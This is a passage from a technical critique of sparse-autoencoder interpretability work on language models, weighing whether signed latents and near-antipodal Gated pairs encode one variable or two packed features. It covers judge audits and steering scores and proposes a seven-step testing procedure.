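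The last row of the table is a bigger problem. Passages from the same side of the same latent should be related if the latent has any consistent meaning, but the judges called them related in only 9 of 12 cases. The rate of "unrelated" judgments therefore runs from 25% for items that should be related to 65% for items that should not. On that scale, the 63% rate for Gated pairs corresponds to about 5% of them being related. With only 30 pairs, though, the 95% interval around 63% runs from 44% to 80%, and 44% would mean that about half of the pairs are related. Having only 12 same-side items adds further uncertainty.

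The result on opposition is more reliable, because both judges correctly labeled all four clear oppositions among the calibration items. It suggests that nameable opposites are rare among these signed latents. But a judge can name an opposition only if both sides make sense, and only 36% of the signed latents had two sides that both judges found at least partly interpretable.

Some genuine variables would also fail this audit. A window of 63 tokens doesn't show how far a token is from the start of a text. A highlighted word doesn't show the model's uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues found latents of that kind hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them. Pairs whose apparent subject changes from text to text would do badly too if the 12 passages came from different documents. The audit is therefore evidence against signed variables with obvious meanings, but much weaker evidence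 for packing.

### Pushing a latent in both directions

Wieciech and colleagues also tested what the latents do. In text where a latent was active, they replaced its activation a with a chosen value a* by editing the activation vector:

x′ = x + (a* − a)·d

They used seven values from the latent's own range, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on 12 held-out passages per latent. For every token in the vocabulary, they recorded how much the edit changed the log-probability that the model gave it as the next token. The Sign-Consistency Score compares the changes from the two extreme values:

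score = −correlation(changes at the most positive value, changes at the most negative value)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. If the positive edit changes their log-probabilities by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and the negative edit changes them by −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 1. If both edits produce the same changes, the score is −1.

| What the researchers pushed | Mean score by site |
|---|---|
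| Signed latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Signed latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, both ways | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Two latents of a Gated pair, "in opposition" | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The signed latents averaged 0.83, and their effects mostly grew steadily with the size of the edit. The researchers conclude that a signed latent acts as one axis, unlike a pair of nonnegative latents.

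The first half of this conclusion is well supported if "axis" means a direction that one can push both ways with opposite effects. Unlike the learned directions, random directions of the same length did not behave like this. But a high score doesn't show that the two ends belong to one variable. Part of any edit passes through the residual stream directly to the next-token logits. Apart from the final normalization, this part reverses exactly when the edit does, whatever the features mean.

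Packing can also produce a moderate score in a network that reads each side separately. Suppose a toy network has 32 outputs, two of which read opposite sides of one line through a ReLU. From rest, where the stored value is 0, a push to 1 raises one output and a push to −1 raises the other, giving a score of 0.03. If the first feature is already present at 0.5, pushing the stored value to 1 raises the first output by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. Pushing it to −1 lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 1, and the score is then 0.47. Wieciech and colleagues edited passages in which the latent was already active, so repeating the test from rest would separate packing from a signed variable more clearly.

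### Does the low score apply to true antipodal pairs?

The second half of the conclusion is puzzling because adding one of two exactly opposite directions is the same as subtracting the other. A perfect antipodal pair should therefore score the same as a signed latent along the same line, given edits of the same size in the same text.

The paper doesn't report the cosines of the 30 Gated pairs. It calls them near-antipodal and says they were selected by "max-weight cosine matching", which pairs items to maximize a total weight, here based on the cosines. This method returns pairs even when no two directions are close to opposite, as in a dictionary of random directions. The paper also doesn't explain what driving two latents "in opposition" involved, or how large the edits were.

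Weak cosines alone would not explain scores this low, however. One can divide the effect of a push into a part r that reverses with the push and a part s that stays the same, such as general damage to the model's predictions:

changes from pushing along d = r + s

changes from pushing along −d = −r + s

If the part that reverses and the part that does not are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, the score is R − S, where R and S are their respective shares of the variance. A score of 0.83 therefore means that about 92% of the variance reverses. For random directions, which score about −0.40, about 30% of the variance reverses.

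Now let the two pushes follow directions with cosine c. If the reversing effects are correlated to the same degree as the directions, and s is common to both pushes, the score becomes

score = −(S + cR)

| Cosine of the two directions | Score if R = 92%, as for signed latents | Score if R = 30%, as for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83 | −0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | −0.55 |
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.70 |

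The reported range for the Gated pairs, −0.71 to −0.38, almost exactly matches the last column, from top to bottom. This suggests that the model responded to these edits much as it responds to random ones. If so, we can infer very little about the angle from the score, because in that column the score is negative even for exactly opposite directions.

The size of the edits could be responsible. For moderate pushes, r grows in proportion to the push and s grows roughly with its square, so smaller pushes in opposite directions have more nearly opposite effects. By this estimate, a random direction that scores −0.40 would score about 0.26 with a push half as large and 0.75 with one a quarter as large. A single score measured at the extreme values therefore can't show whether two latents share a line.

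A simple control would be to push one latent of each Gated pair both ways along its own decoder direction. If the latent scored 0.8 alone while the pair scored −0.5 with edits of the same size, the two decoder directions would not be opposite enough to count as one line. If it also scored −0.5 alone, pairing would not be the cause of the low score. Without this control or the cosines, it is unclear whether the result applies to true antipodal pairs.

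The audit is also hard to interpret without the cosines. If the Gated pairs are close to opposite, the 63% verdict is some evidence that Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B store unrelated things in opposite directions. If their cosines are weak, the judges were only comparing unrelated latents.

### How do the dense pairs compare?

The dense pairs that Sun and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B differ from the Gated pairs in several ways. Their antipodality scores are mostly high, so their opposition is not in doubt. Sun and colleagues chose them partly for their density, and their plot of steering results includes only pairs with at least one latent active on more than 20% of tokens. The audited autoencoders have an L0 of about 64, which means an average density of 0.2% to 0.4%, depending on their width. These autoencoders were also trained on other models, and on attention and MLP outputs as well as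 the residual stream.

Steering toward either latent of a context-binding pair usually changed the text in the intended direction, whereas the Gated pairs had a low Sign-Consistency Score. Although these results appear contradictory, one pair could in principle produce both, because the score fully penalizes damage common to both directions and the steering experiment mostly does not. The judge in that experiment only compared each continuation with two subjects, so damage that made continuations worse without favoring either subject would have little effect on the result.

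There is evidence that each dense context-binding pair forms a line whose two directions affect the text differently, but it doesn't settle whether the subjects at the two ends are values of one variable. The model uses the entropy pair's line, but the quantity along that line may be one-sided, as it almost certainly is for position pairs.

For signed latents in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, the interventions support the view that a direction works with either sign, but the audit indicates that its two ends rarely have nameable opposite meanings. Packing seems most plausible for sparse antipodal pairs in language models, and nobody has published interventions on such pairs with known cosines.

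### An order for testing a suspected pair

The following order puts the cheap checks first and leaves interpretation until the line itself is secure.

1. Measure the encoder and decoder cosines separately, and confirm that both latents are active on real text. If either cosine is much weaker than −0.9, the two latents span a plane, and one should not treat them as halves of a line.
2. Train several autoencoders from different random weights. If the same line doesn't reappear, the autoencoder may have chosen one of many equally good axes in a subspace, which is a serious possibility for dense pairs.
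3. Plot the projection x · d for a large sample of tokens, including those on which neither latent is active. A cluster near the offset with values on both sides suggests a resting value. If there is no cluster, retrain on shorter texts or a different mix of texts and see whether the zero moves.
4. Push along the line from tokens at rest, in both directions and with several sizes of edit. Do the same with random directions of equal length and with each latent alone. If the line has no more effect than a random direction, the model may store something there without using it at this point.
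5. Compare what the two halves affect. On tokens where one latent is active, set only that latent's contribution to zero, then do the same for the other. In a signed variable that later layers read as one number, both edits should change the same outputs, in opposite directions. Exclusive or packed concepts that later layers read separately should affect different outputs.
6. Write texts that call for both ends at once, such as a contract for the sale of birdsong recordings. If the model handles each subject well alone but loses track of both when they occur together, and the projection falls to its resting value, packing is the likely explanation. If the projection takes an intermediate value and the output is intermediate too, a signed variable is more likely.
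7. Label the two sides last, with judges who don't know which items are controls. The controls should include random pairings and many more than 12 same-side items. Show the judges passages from one document and passages from many documents in separate trials, because a pair can have a clear contrast within each text and no fixed one across texts.
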